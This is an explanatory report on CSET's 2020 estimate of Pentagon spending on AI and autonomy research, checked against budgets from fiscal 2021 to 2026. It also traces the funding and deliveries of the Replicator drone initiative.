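# CSET's 2020 assessment of US military AI spending, compared with later budgets

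## What the 2020 report counted and what it found

The US Department of Defense (DOD, or "the Pentagon"), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, funds artificial intelligence (AI) research through hundreds of separate budget entries. In October 2020, Margarita Konaev, Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk, Tina Huang and Ilya Rahkovsky of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, tried to add up those entries. Their report, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, estimated how much the armed services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, were investing in AI and autonomy.

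CSET wrote its 2020 report for the people who oversee military spending. Many in Washington worried that Chinese government spending on AI would give China an advantage over the United States, and Congress needed to know what the US military was buying in response. The Pentagon published headline figures of $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI in its fiscal 2021 request, but CSET considered the nature and scope of the spending still too unclear for proper oversight. A companion volume, subtitled *A Strategic Assessment* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), examined how the technology might affect deterrence, combat and alliances.

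### Reading the defense budget

A request is what the president asks Congress for, and an appropriation is what Congress provides by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on this process notes that the Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation. Each budget covers a fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. FY2020 had just ended when the CSET report came out.

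With each budget request, the services and agencies send Congress "justification books" that describe every research program and its cost. One cost table in the FY2020 books covers seven years. The FY2018 and FY2019 columns show money that Congress had already provided, the FY2020 column shows the request, and the FY2021 to FY2024 columns show out-year figures. The out-year figures, which Congress had not appropriated, come from the Pentagon's five-year plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on that plan describes it as a projection.

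Even the figures for past years can change. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for the Defense Research Sciences program lists $432 million for FY2018 in the previous President's Budget and $403 million in the current one. Congress had cut $14.5 million, another $11.8 million had gone to small-business research programs, and $2.6 million had been reprogrammed, or moved to another purpose.

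The Pentagon also sorts research by how close it is to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) reproduces the official definitions:

- Basic research seeks knowledge of fundamental phenomena with no specific product in mind.
- Applied research looks for ways to meet a recognized military need, and stops short of developing a system.
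- Advanced research, officially "advanced technology development", builds subsystems and tries them in field experiments or simulated environments to show that a technology is feasible.

Together these make up the science and technology program, the only part of the budget that CSET counted. Later stages cover realistic prototypes, engineering for production and upgrades to equipment already in service.

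The science and technology program is divided into program elements, each with its own code. In 0601153N, for example, "06" stands for research and development, "01" for basic research and "N" for the Navy. Program elements contain projects, and projects contain smaller lines of work that CSET called components. DARPA's Defense Research Sciences is a program element with six projects. One of them, Math and Computer Sciences, includes a component called World Modelers, an effort to build models that warn of food and water crises. The FY2020 request for World Modelers was $17.5 million.

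### How the authors counted

Konaev and colleagues extracted everything in basic, applied and advanced research from the FY2020 justification books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA. That gave them 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components, each with a written description and, usually, a cost. They then searched the descriptions for keywords.

The report uses separate lists for AI and autonomy because the two differ. It cites the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, which defines AI as the ability of machines to do work that normally requires human intelligence. For autonomy, it uses a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, between automated systems, which follow fixed rules, and autonomous systems, which can devise and choose among courses of action using information about the world. A drone may be autonomous with very little of what a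 computer scientist would call AI, and a program that translates documents may use a lot of AI without being autonomous in the military sense.

The autonomy list has about forty terms, including "unmanned", "robot", "swarm" and "human-machine teaming". The AI list has about a hundred and came from an earlier CSET project on recognizing AI research in scientific papers. It includes "machine learning", "computer vision" and "neural network", along with technical terms such as "fuzzy clustering". It has no entry for "language model", which reflects when it was compiled.

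| Tier | All | Autonomy | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program elements | 143 | 44 | 13 | 9 |
| Projects | 674 | 201 | 62 | 36 |
| Components | 2,312 | 789 | 287 | 198 |

Any search of this kind misses some relevant programs and counts some money for unrelated research, and DARPA's budget book has examples of both. The World Modelers description mentions advances in "machine reading and learning", which an exact search for "machine learning" would miss. The same search would match the Young Faculty Award, a $17 million-a-year program for junior academics, but machine learning is only one of its fifteen listed research topics, which also include infectious disease dynamics.

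The components also differ in size. The Army's 436 autonomy components cost $2.9 billion over FY2018 to FY2020, or under $7 million each, while the Navy's 108 cost $4.9 billion, or about $45 million each. The Army divides its budget more finely, so any count out of the 789 components reflects the Army more than anyone else.

### Three totals for the same budget

Once the descriptions had their tags, the authors still had to decide whose costs to add. They did it three ways.

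The component estimate adds up the cost of every tagged component. It matches the actual work most closely, but CSET expected it to be too low because component costs are missing for some projects. Component costs also stop at FY2020, so every figure in the report for FY2021 to FY2024 is based on the larger units.

The program-element estimate adds up the full cost of every tagged element, so it includes unrelated research that shares an element with AI work. It omits AI work in elements whose own descriptions contain no keyword.

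The maximum estimate starts with the full cost of the tagged elements, then adds tagged projects in untagged elements and tagged components in untagged projects. It therefore includes AI work that a count of tagged elements alone would miss, but it still includes all the non-AI spending within those elements.

The table gives the results from Konaev and colleagues in millions of dollars for FY2018 to FY2020 combined. The last row is the sum of the four rows above it.

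| | AI, component | AI, element | AI, maximum | Autonomy, component | Autonomy, element | Autonomy, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,194 | 896 | 2,227 | 2,873 | 3,982 | 5,735 |
| Navy | 2,465 | 1,417 | 3,655 | 4,866 | 1,885 | 5,345 |
| Air Force | 642 | 481 | 1,482 | 2,861 | 1,026 | 3,918 |
| DARPA | 1,586 | 3,110 | 4,200 | 4,938 | 7,437 | 8,446 |
| Total | 5,887 | 5,904 | 11,564 | 15,538 | 14,330 | 23,444 |

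Over three years, AI research came to about $5.9 billion by component, $5.9 billion by program element, and $11.6 billion at most. Autonomy came to about $15.5 billion by component, $14.3 billion by program element, and $23.4 billion at most. Each total combines two years of appropriated money with one year of requested money.

The first two AI totals match only because errors in opposite directions happen to cancel, so the match does not confirm them. DARPA's program-element figure is almost double its component figure, while the other three organizations all have higher component figures than program-element figures.

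The Navy's autonomy row shows that counting by program element can greatly understate spending. Only two Navy elements were tagged as autonomy, at a full cost of $1.9 billion, while tagged Navy components totaled $4.9 billion. Even if all $1.9 billion went to autonomy, another $3 billion of tagged work must be in elements whose descriptions don't mention it.

Adding the AI and autonomy totals together would also double-count some money, since 198 components appear in both. The report's overlap percentages for each service imply that roughly $4 billion of the $5.9 billion in AI components also counts as autonomy. Counting that money only once gives a combined total of about $17.4 billion by component, rather than $21.4 billion.

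### The basic research example

Counted by program element, basic research appeared to receive the most military AI funding, with $3.2 billion over the three years, compared with $2.5 billion for applied research and $0.2 billion for advanced research. Konaev and colleagues found that three program elements accounted for about 80 percent of the apparent funding for basic AI research.

The first is DARPA's Defense Research Sciences. Two of its six projects and 19 of its 50 components concerned AI, and those components cost $483 million from FY2018 to FY2020. The second, the Navy's element of the same name, had AI terms in eight of its 15 components, worth $846 million. The third is the Air Force's University Research Initiatives, which pays for academic work across science and engineering. Its description lists artificial intelligence with nanotechnology and sensor networks, but none of its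 six components contained an AI keyword.

The report sets these three-year component costs beside the elements' seven-year costs of $2.9 billion, $3.4 billion and $1.15 billion. It notes that the periods differ, but the comparison still makes the AI share look smaller than it was. The budget exhibits allow a comparison over the same three years. DARPA's element cost $1,258 million, and AI components made up 38 percent of it. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2* (2019) gives $1,417 million for its element, with AI components making up 60 percent. The U.S. Air Force's exhibit (2019) gives $481 million, with no identifiable AI share. The Navy and Air Force amounts are also those services' entire AI totals by program element in the table above, so the Air Force total comes entirely from a program whose description mentions AI in passing.

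Across the three elements, about 42 percent of the money went to components with AI in their descriptions. The 2020 report was right that the apparent total was inflated, by a factor of a little over two.

The true figure could be lower still, because a component, like an element, can combine relevant and unrelated work. One Navy component, "Air, Ground and Sea Vehicles", cost $170 million over the three years. Its text covers unmanned aircraft and collaboration among autonomous systems, as well as hull coatings, corrosion and the physics of jet noise. "Unmanned" is on CSET's autonomy list and "autonomous system" is on its AI list. If the search tagged this component, all $170 million went into the totals.

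### Findings and warnings

The report made few predictions. Most of its conclusions describe the FY2020 budget or warn of what could follow if nothing changed. Five of them are specific enough to check against later budgets and events.

1. Little military AI research was unrelated to autonomy. More than two-thirds of the AI money also counted as autonomy research, while less than a third of the autonomy money counted as AI. The shares varied a good deal: all of the Air Force's AI money overlapped with autonomy, and just under half of the Army's did. The authors worried about neglect of AI that runs purely as software, and gave cyber defense as a case where more research could be timely.

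2. The Pentagon was funding less basic AI research than its budget seemed to show. The authors argued that breakthroughs with a lasting payoff depend on long-term fundamental work. They added that Chinese public spending appeared to favor applied research, which left the United States an opening.

3. Few programs mentioned trust or safety, and the neglect could stall the fielding of AI. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 autonomy components and 11 of the 287 AI components. Most programs also made no mention of qualities such as robustness, reliability or explainability. In the short term, the authors warned, this could hold back AI tools that advise commanders; over the longer term it could keep AI systems out of operational use.

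4. Public debate overemphasized drone swarms, fully autonomous weapons and the handing of battlefield decisions to machines. The research programs themselves aimed mostly to augment human judgment, and human-machine teaming ran through all of them.

5. The Pentagon should report its AI spending more clearly. The authors asked for overall funding levels for autonomy and AI, the overlap between the two, and the amount going to basic AI research.

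These findings are not equally well supported. The first is partly a product of the keyword lists. Seven of the AI terms contain an autonomy term (including "autonomous vehicle", "classification algorithm" and "human robot"), so anything they flag is counted in both categories. The autonomy list also includes the bare words "algorithm" and "predictive", which appear in descriptions of almost any machine-learning project, whether or not it involves a vehicle. Konaev and colleagues published no breakdown by keyword, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it can only increase the overlap. There was probably more AI research unrelated to unmanned systems than the report suggests.

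CSET's researchers judged safety by reading the programs rather than counting keywords, because military writers use words like "robust" and "security" so freely that a search would return mostly false hits. Experts outside CSET, including some at DOD, saw the analysis and largely agreed with it. The researchers also credited DARPA with a substantial set of programs on deception-resistant, explainable and assured AI. The count of "trust" is a weaker measure, since a project on explaining a machine's reasoning to its operator may never use the word.

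The argument behind the warning is stronger than the count. People can trust machines too little or too much. Experiments have found that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human forecasters. Investigators of the 2003 incidents in which US Patriot missile batteries killed friendly forces partly blamed uncritical trust in automation. In the companion volume, Konaev and colleagues wrote more bluntly that many of the projects under way would never come to fruition, and that others would reach the field but see little use.

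The fourth finding draws on program managers' public descriptions of early-stage research. These are good evidence of what laboratories were working on in 2019, but weaker evidence of what the military would buy. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

### What lay outside the count

CSET's totals leave out most of the places where a military spends money on AI. They exclude procurement, the purchase of finished equipment, and all development after the advanced research stage. Most of the research budget goes to that later development. In FY2024, science and technology, which covers the earlier stages, received $21.5 billion, about 15 percent of the main research accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on research funding. The totals also exclude classified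 research because the Pentagon puts it under a late-stage category. CSET was "moderately confident" in its estimates and suggested reading them more as a sign of priorities than as a set of accounts.

A count from the previous year gives some idea of what was missing. In 2019 the Bloomberg Government analyst Chris Cornillie, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, searched the same year's research request with only five terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, neural network and predictive analytics. But he searched the later development stages too, and every part of the Pentagon. He found 346 activities worth $4 billion for FY2020 alone. (CSET's report cites this count as 222 activities, which is the figure for the military services only.)

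The Office of the Secretary of Defense was the largest source of AI money in Cornillie's count, with $1.3 billion. CSET did not search that office's budget. It also missed the $209 million requested for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the centerpiece of the Pentagon's AI effort, because the center belonged to none of the organizations CSET covered.

For the organizations that both counts include, the results are close. Cornillie found $1.6 billion in the services and $506 million at DARPA, about $2.1 billion for the year. CSET's component estimate averages just under $2 billion a year. Some of that agreement must be luck, since one search used fewer terms but covered more stages of development than the other. Still, the agreement makes $2 billion a year a reasonable figure to use for unclassified AI research in the services and DARPA around 2020, and suggests that the maximum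 estimate of nearly $4 billion is too high.

The total depends at least as much on definitions as on coverage. When Cornillie added "autonomy" and "autonomous" to his search, the total rose from $4 billion to more than $7.9 billion.

Cornillie also tested whether program managers mention AI because it is fashionable, which Konaev and colleagues raise only as a possibility. The same five terms had matched just 123 activities, worth $1.4 billion, in the FY2019 request, so AI funding had apparently almost tripled in a year. But of the 254 AI activities carried over from FY2019, more than 70 (over a quarter) had shown no recognizable AI content the year before. He acknowledged that some of these programs may have added machine learning to existing tools.

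## Research and AI budgets from fiscal 2021 to 2025

Only one table in the 2020 report covers years after FY2020. Its figures for FY2021 to FY2024 are the Pentagon's own plans as of early 2019, not CSET forecasts. Konaev and colleagues calculated them by adding up the AI-tagged research in each yearly column of the FY2020 justification books. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the two total rows are sums of CSET's figures.

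| | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2020 | FY2021 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, by element | 1,009 | 1,087 | 1,061 | 1,065 | 1,063 | 1,053 | 1,056 |
| Applied, by element | 815 | 851 | 880 | 909 | 916 | 975 | 996 |
| Advanced, by element | 51 | 44 | 107 | 130 | 136 | 146 | 145 |
| Total, by element | 1,875 | 1,982 | 2,048 | 2,104 | 2,115 | 2,174 | 2,197 |
| Total, maximum | 3,573 | 3,853 | 4,139 | 3,234 | 3,241 | 3,375 | 3,442 |

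Planned funding for AI research, counted by program element, rises 7 percent between FY2020 and FY2024. This is less than 2 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which soon ran well above that rate. Funding increases by $116 million for applied research and $38 million for advanced research, but falls by $5 million for basic research.

The maximum estimate falls 22 percent, from $4.1 billion in FY2020 to $3.2 billion in FY2021, but this is probably an artifact of the data. Component cost figures end at FY2020, so from FY2021 the estimate leaves out AI components inside untagged projects. Applied and advanced research, where much of the AI money was outside the tagged elements, accounts for $872 million of the $905 million fall. Funding for the tagged elements grows that year. The maximum estimate then rises 6 percent from FY2021 to FY2024.

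### Three basic research lines against the plan

The basic research row is the easiest to check because it is the sum of only three program elements: Defense Research Sciences at DARPA, the Navy's element of the same name, and the Air Force's University Research Initiatives. The figures in the DARPA, Navy and Air Force exhibits add up to CSET's row in every year. They also show that the total was flat because planned growth of about 2 percent a year in the Navy and Air Force lines would offset a planned cut in DARPA's line, from $432 million in FY2020 to $382 million in FY2024.

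University groups follow these lines closely because universities perform more than half of the Pentagon's basic research. The Association of American Universities (AAU) lists final amounts for FY2021 to FY2023 and the requests for FY2023 and FY2024. A separate AAU summary gives the FY2022 request for DARPA. The other early requests come from testimony by the Coalition for National Security Research, an alliance of universities, companies and associations, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022*. Southern Illinois University's page *FY27 Appropriations* (2026) gives the FY2024 amounts for the Navy and Air Force. Dashes mark two DARPA figures that these tables omit.

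| $ millions | FY2021 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, planned in 2019 | 431.4 | 414.4 | 392.6 | 382.4 |
| DARPA, requested | – | 395.8 | 401.9 | 311.5 |
| DARPA, appropriated | 476.0 | 445.8 | 404.4 | – |
| Navy, planned in 2019 | 472.2 | 483.2 | 492.6 | 502.2 |
| Navy, requested | 467.2 | 484.4 | 499.1 | 540.9 |
| Navy, appropriated | 490.0 | 523.4 | 541.5 | 557.2 |
| Air Force, planned in 2019 | 161.9 | 165.1 | 168.3 | 171.7 |
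| Air Force, requested | 161.9 | 162.4 | 171.2 | 182.4 |
| Air Force, appropriated | 196.9 | 187.4 | 206.2 | 185.5 |

Through FY2023, the Navy and Air Force requests stayed within 2 percent of the plan, and the two DARPA requests within 5 percent. Congress departed further from the plan, appropriating $3.47 billion for the three lines from FY2021 to FY2023, about 9 percent more than the planned $3.18 billion. CSET's table therefore understated basic research funding but correctly showed it staying flat, as combined appropriations were $1,163 million in FY2021, $1,157 million in FY2022, and $1,152 million in FY2023.

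In FY2024, the Pentagon departed from the plan, requesting 19 percent less than planned for DARPA's line and 8 percent more for the Navy's.

Transfers and cuts also change budgets after Congress appropriates them. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a page in a commercial database of government budgets, lists the "actual" amount for each past year, meaning the budget authority left after those changes, not cash paid out. DARPA's actuals for FY2021 to FY2023 were 5 to 7 percent below the appropriations. For the Navy's line, the gap in HigherGov is 2 to 4 percent. DARPA's actual for FY2024 was $280 million, more than a quarter below the 2019 plan.

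The Pentagon can make some of these shifts without a vote. Under the rules restated in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, it needs prior approval only when transfers into or out of a research line exceed $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less.

### Why Congress kept adding money

The additions to these three lines fit a wider pattern: the Pentagon repeatedly requested less for early-stage research than Congress had just provided, and Congress restored much of the money. The FY2022 request would have cut basic research by 15 percent to $2.28 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), but Congress raised it to $2.76 billion. For FY2023 the Pentagon requested $16.5 billion for the whole science and technology program and received $22.4 billion. For FY2024 it proposed a 20 percent cut. AIP's *FY24 Budget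 Outlook* reports that the House proposed cutting 13 percent and the Senate 9 percent. The final figure was $21.5 billion, a cut of about 4 percent. Comparing a request with the previous year's appropriation therefore shows cuts that mostly did not take effect.

The coalition had asked for an increase of at least 6 percent in science and technology funding for FY2022, citing recommendations from bodies including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress. Congress increased the funding by 12 percent, but basic research funding rose by only 3 percent.

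The gap between stages widened the following year. In AAU's figures, advanced research grew 51 percent between FY2021 and FY2023, applied research 21 percent and basic research 7 percent. Basic research fell from 16 percent of the science and technology program to 13 percent. These totals cover all of science, so they don't show AI spending separately. But the shift away from basic research went against CSET's case for fundamental research, mainly because Congress directed most of its extra money to later stages.

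### Fiscal 2025 and after

The FY2025 amounts for individual budget lines are harder to interpret because they are closer to an agreed operating plan than to decisions written into law. Congress never passed a regular defense appropriations act for that year and funded the Pentagon through a full-year continuing resolution, a law that largely holds spending at earlier levels and purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations* (2025) explains that this law came without the usual table of amounts for each program. Congress told the Pentagon to submit its own detailed plan after consulting the appropriations subcommittees, and the Pentagon did so in May 2025, more than seven months into the fiscal year.

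On that basis, the Navy's line received $496 million in FY2025, down from $557 million. The Air Force's line fell from $185 million to $146 million. HigherGov lists $293 million for DARPA's line.

For FY2026, SIU lists final amounts of $528 million for the Navy and $101 million for the Air Force, whose line has fallen by half since FY2023. DARPA's basic research probably hasn't ended, although the FY2026 request for its line is zero. According to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), which lists the cost of each research line, the request for basic research across the department fell by $208 million that year. DARPA's line had been $293 million, so the remaining lines together must have gained about $85 million, and some of DARPA's work may have moved into them.

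### What a rise or fall says about AI

The total for a budget line shows very little about AI spending unless the line's contents are known. On the weak assumption that AI components kept their earlier shares (38 percent of DARPA's line, 60 percent of the Navy's and nothing identifiable in the Air Force's), the three lines would have included about $475 million for AI in FY2021 and $479 million in FY2023, compared with $446 million in the FY2020 request.

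The total for this DARPA budget line can fall while the computing research within it grows. The math and computer sciences project, which contained World Modelers, accounted for 43 percent of the line in FY2018. In 2019, DARPA planned to raise that share to 55 percent in FY2021, increasing the project's funding by $16 million while slightly reducing the line's total.

The Air Force line, University Research Initiatives, is the worst guide of the three to military AI. Its halving since FY2023 is bad news for university science but almost no evidence about military AI. The line pays for laboratory equipment as well as research, so an extra $35 million from Congress could buy instruments for almost any science. In FY2020, the equipment program that the Army, Navy and Air Force fund through such lines made 172 awards from 724 proposals. Some of the line's later decline also reflects a transfer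 of work. HigherGov's *University Research Initiatives* notes that part of the work was due to pass to the Space Force, which had a line of the same name worth $14 million in FY2024.

Congress exceeded the plan by 9 percent, but for the same reason, basic AI research did not necessarily get 9 percent more than CSET expected.

### The Pentagon's own AI totals

The Pentagon's headline figures are hard to compare from year to year, even though they are labeled "AI" or "autonomy". Konaev and colleagues quote $927 million for AI and machine learning and $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems in the FY2020 budget, against $800 million and $1.7 billion in the FY2021 request. Read as a trend, these figures would mean a one-year cut of 14 percent in AI and more than half in autonomy, while the Pentagon was describing both as priorities.

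The descriptions changed along with the amounts. The FY2020 heading covered "unmanned and autonomous systems" and listed an armed surface vessel, an undersea vehicle and autonomous logistics platforms. The FY2021 heading was just "autonomy", with an emphasis on human-machine teaming. An uncrewed ship can be expensive even if its software is modest, so dropping or keeping a few vessels can change the total by more than any change in research. The headline figures alone don't show how much of the $2 billion difference came from the new heading. The AI figure is a little steadier because in both years it centered on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, a program for recognizing objects in images.

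Each label worked more like a list of flagship projects than a count of all military AI. Cornillie's total for FY2020 was more than four times the Pentagon's $927 million. A total based on flagship projects can shrink when one of them loses favor, even if AI spreads through hundreds of other programs.

### Clearer accounting, in part

Neither the 2025 R-1 book nor the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) has a row for AI or autonomy in its summary tables, though the R-1 would be a natural place for the totals that CSET had asked for. The tables group research money by stage and by broad program, with separate rows for space, special operations and classified work.

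The Army made part of its AI research easier to see in its budget. In the FY2020 budget documents, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology" was a project within the program element for combat vehicles. The FY2022 request introduced a separate $10 million element for basic research in AI and machine learning, and by FY2024 the Army had a separate AI and machine learning element for each of the three research stages.

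| Army AI elements, $ millions | FY2024 actual | FY2025 actual | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 10.2 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| Applied research | 23.7 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Advanced research | 23.9 | 25.0 | 20.5 | 37.5 |
| Total | 57.8 | 52.0 | 41.2 | 68.2 |

These are the kind of figures CSET wanted, and the basic research row requires no keyword search, but they cover a small part of the field. CSET's component estimate for the Army averaged about $400 million a year, roughly seven times the FY2024 total here. Unless the Army cut its AI research drastically in between, most of it was still inside elements named for vehicles, soldiers or networks. The improvement may not last, because the FY2027 request includes no money for any of the three elements. The Army may have moved the work back into larger lines, where it would again be hard to find.

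According to HigherGov, the Pentagon gave no forecasts for individual budget lines in its FY2026 request. CSET's table for FY2021 to FY2024 depended entirely on such forecasts, so no one could build an equivalent from the FY2026 budget documents.

### Research on trust and safety

CSET also called for more research, across disciplines and under operational conditions, on what makes people trust machines. It recommended that the Pentagon consider making trust a regular theme of its work on human-machine teams. None of the Army's basic, applied or advanced research elements in the 2025 and 2026 R-1 books has trust, safety or assurance in its title. That proves little by itself, since CSET found the existing work inside elements with other names, but it means the titles wouldn't show any growth in this research.

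Two of those elements can be traced for a short period. The Air Force's "Human Effectiveness Applied Research" included research on human trust, which aimed to measure and calibrate how airmen rely on autonomous systems. In the coalition's table, the request for the whole element rose from $115 million in FY2021 to $136 million in FY2022. But Congress had provided $134 million in FY2021, so the FY2022 request was only about 2 percent above the previous year's funding, and the trust research was only one part of the element.

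The second is Defense Research Sciences at DARPA, the agency whose safety programs CSET rated most highly. It was the only DARPA basic research element that CSET tagged as AI, and its budget fell from $476 million in FY2021 to $293 million in FY2025. The main basic research budget behind CSET's best examples therefore shrank in the years when CSET had hoped such work would expand. This does not prove that safety research declined, because DARPA programs are meant to end after a few years and their successors can appear under another code or at the applied stage.

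## Replicator, 2023 to 2025

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems by August 2025. An attritable system is a drone or other uncrewed vehicle cheap enough that the military accepts losing it. In the Department of Defense's November 2023 transcript, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*, Hicks put the likely price at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per system. Replicator was open to air, land, sea and space systems.

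Hicks intended Replicator mainly to offset the Chinese military's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), many cheap systems spread combat power across more places, which makes it harder to destroy, and an enemy may have to fire expensive missiles at cheap drones. Pentagon officials drew on the war in Ukraine, where by some estimates Ukrainian forces were using 10,000 such systems a month.

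Hicks also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys things, an aim she and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman describe in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), their history of the initiative. Promising military projects often fail between a working prototype and mass production. If senior leaders could take one group of projects from prototype to mass production in two years, they could repeat the process for other needs.

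### Why a research budget could not have shown it

CSET searched early-stage research in the FY2020 budget books, three years before Replicator began. A later search of the same kind would also have missed the program, because Replicator mostly expanded production of existing weapons.

One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles an area and then dives into a target. Ukraine had already used Switchblades in combat, and the Army was preparing to buy the 600 before Replicator selected it. Aditi Kumar was then deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology and that coordinated Replicator. At a panel transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), she recalled that production had still been in the single digits. Money to build more of them is procurement, which CSET left out.

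Replicator also had no budget line of its own. "The money is in the programs," Hicks told reporters, meaning that the services' existing drone programs would receive extra funds or faster approvals. She expected the Pentagon to add up the total mostly in retrospect. Outsiders can't calculate it because the Pentagon classified the quantities and declined to disclose the funding for each system.

CSET's count may well contain some of the research behind these systems. It could not contain the decision to buy them in bulk.

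### Following the money

Before the launch, Hicks's team estimated that Replicator would need about $500 million in its first year and about the same amount from the FY2025 budget. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had the first year's funding. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) attributes "approximately $300 million" to the FY2024 appropriations act and the rest to other Pentagon funds.

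Other official accounts give different figures. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the act lists "more than $200 million" for Replicator. The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to reprogram FY2023 money and a further $200 million in FY2024 appropriations. Those two amounts add up to $500 million, apparently by coincidence.

According to Hicks and Sherman, Congress had still not passed the FY2024 budget in early 2024, so the Pentagon asked to move FY2023 money out of programs that were spending too slowly to use it. Four congressional committees would normally review such a request, but Senate appropriators did not wait for them. They canceled the funding that the Pentagon had offered to give up and appropriated the money again in the FY2024 act. The Pentagon and Congress agreed to acknowledge only a rough total, lower than the real one, because naming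 the budget lines would have shown what kinds of systems the Pentagon was buying.

On this account, the $300 million request and the "more than $200 million" appropriation were the same money, so adding them counts it twice. A Pentagon statement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon secures $500M for first tranche of Replicator systems* supports this by describing the roughly $300 million in the act as having "fully satisfied" the reprogramming request. C4ISRNET's *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (2024) also supports it, noting that Hicks had called the two routes alternatives, although the article suggested that the Pentagon might be using both.

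The other $200 million for FY2024 is harder to trace. Officials told reporters that some of it would come from underspent accounts. They also mentioned other FY2024 appropriations and that spring's supplemental national security law as possible sources.

For FY2025 the Pentagon requested about $500 million. DefenseScoop's *Senate appropriators recommend 'full funding' for Replicator* reports that the Senate committee supported the full amount and considered adding more. But a full-year continuing resolution replaced that year's regular defense act. In July 2025, a reconciliation law (a one-time spending package outside the annual defense act) provided $500 million to prevent delays in delivering attritable autonomous systems and to speed up their delivery. Hicks and Sherman regard this as making up for the missing FY2025 funds, which is consistent with the amount and purpose. But the law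 came less than two months before Replicator's deadline, too late to pay for much of what troops had received by then.

| Money | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| FY2023 funds the Pentagon asked to move | Reportedly $300 million | Reprogramming request, met through the FY2024 act |
| FY2024 act | About $300 million (publicly "more than $200 million") | Appropriation |
| Other FY2024 sources | About $200 million | Existing funds redirected by the Pentagon |
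| FY2025 budget | About $500 million | Request, with no regular appropriation |
| July 2025 reconciliation law | $500 million | One-time appropriation |

None of these amounts is money paid out. In August 2024 Hicks reported that contracts had reached nine figures, or at least $100 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny*. That money was committed but not necessarily spent. It is also unclear exactly which spending belongs to Replicator. DIU received $983 million for FY2024, and Kumar said it put some of its budget into autonomous systems, only part of which counted as Replicator.

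### A small share of the budget

Hicks and Sherman write that Hicks publicly described the cost as "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget". The actual share was about 0.06 percent, or $500 million of the $824.5 billion in the FY2024 defense act. At 0.5 percent, the cost would have been more than $4 billion.

In the official Department of Defense transcript, Hicks says "less than 0.5 percent", which is true but not very informative. She may also have been thinking of cheap autonomous systems in general, since she referred to "this space in general" when a reporter repeated the figure. By August 2024 she was giving the figure as 0.059 percent, which is about right.

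Replicator was also small compared with the research CSET had counted. The component estimate for autonomy research averages about $5.2 billion a year, roughly ten times Replicator's annual budget.

### What the Pentagon bought and delivered

Hicks approved a first group of systems in December 2023, and the Pentagon announced part of it the following May. It included the Switchblade 600, uncrewed boats, counter-drone equipment and some systems that remain secret. A second group followed in the summer of 2024. The Pentagon has also confirmed that it chose the Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones from the defense company Anduril and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. By November 2024, more than 30 companies had received hardware or software contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors.

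The first deliveries came in May 2024. Hicks had told reporters that the test of success was whether the Pentagon fielded thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In January 2025, just before leaving office, she said the initiative was on track.

The best public evidence on deliveries comes from T.S. Allen, a former director of the drone effort at DIU. At the Brookings event in August 2025, he said that troops had received hundreds of drones by the time he left a couple of months earlier, and that thousands more were on contract and still being produced. He counted this as "mission accomplished", but it did not meet Hicks's test because the drones on order had not yet reached the field.

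The Congressional Research Service also reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025, but it cites the same event, so its report is not independent confirmation. No public count covers the last weeks before the deadline. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that they don't know whether the Pentagon met its goal in time. They mention that wind and wildfires in Southern California interrupted production at the Switchblade's manufacturer, though it was only one of several suppliers. Replicator probably missed its target, perhaps by a wide margin.

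Allen also described one Army brigade that had no modern drones a year before Replicator supplied it with three types. Its commander rated them among his most lethal weapons in recent exercises. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

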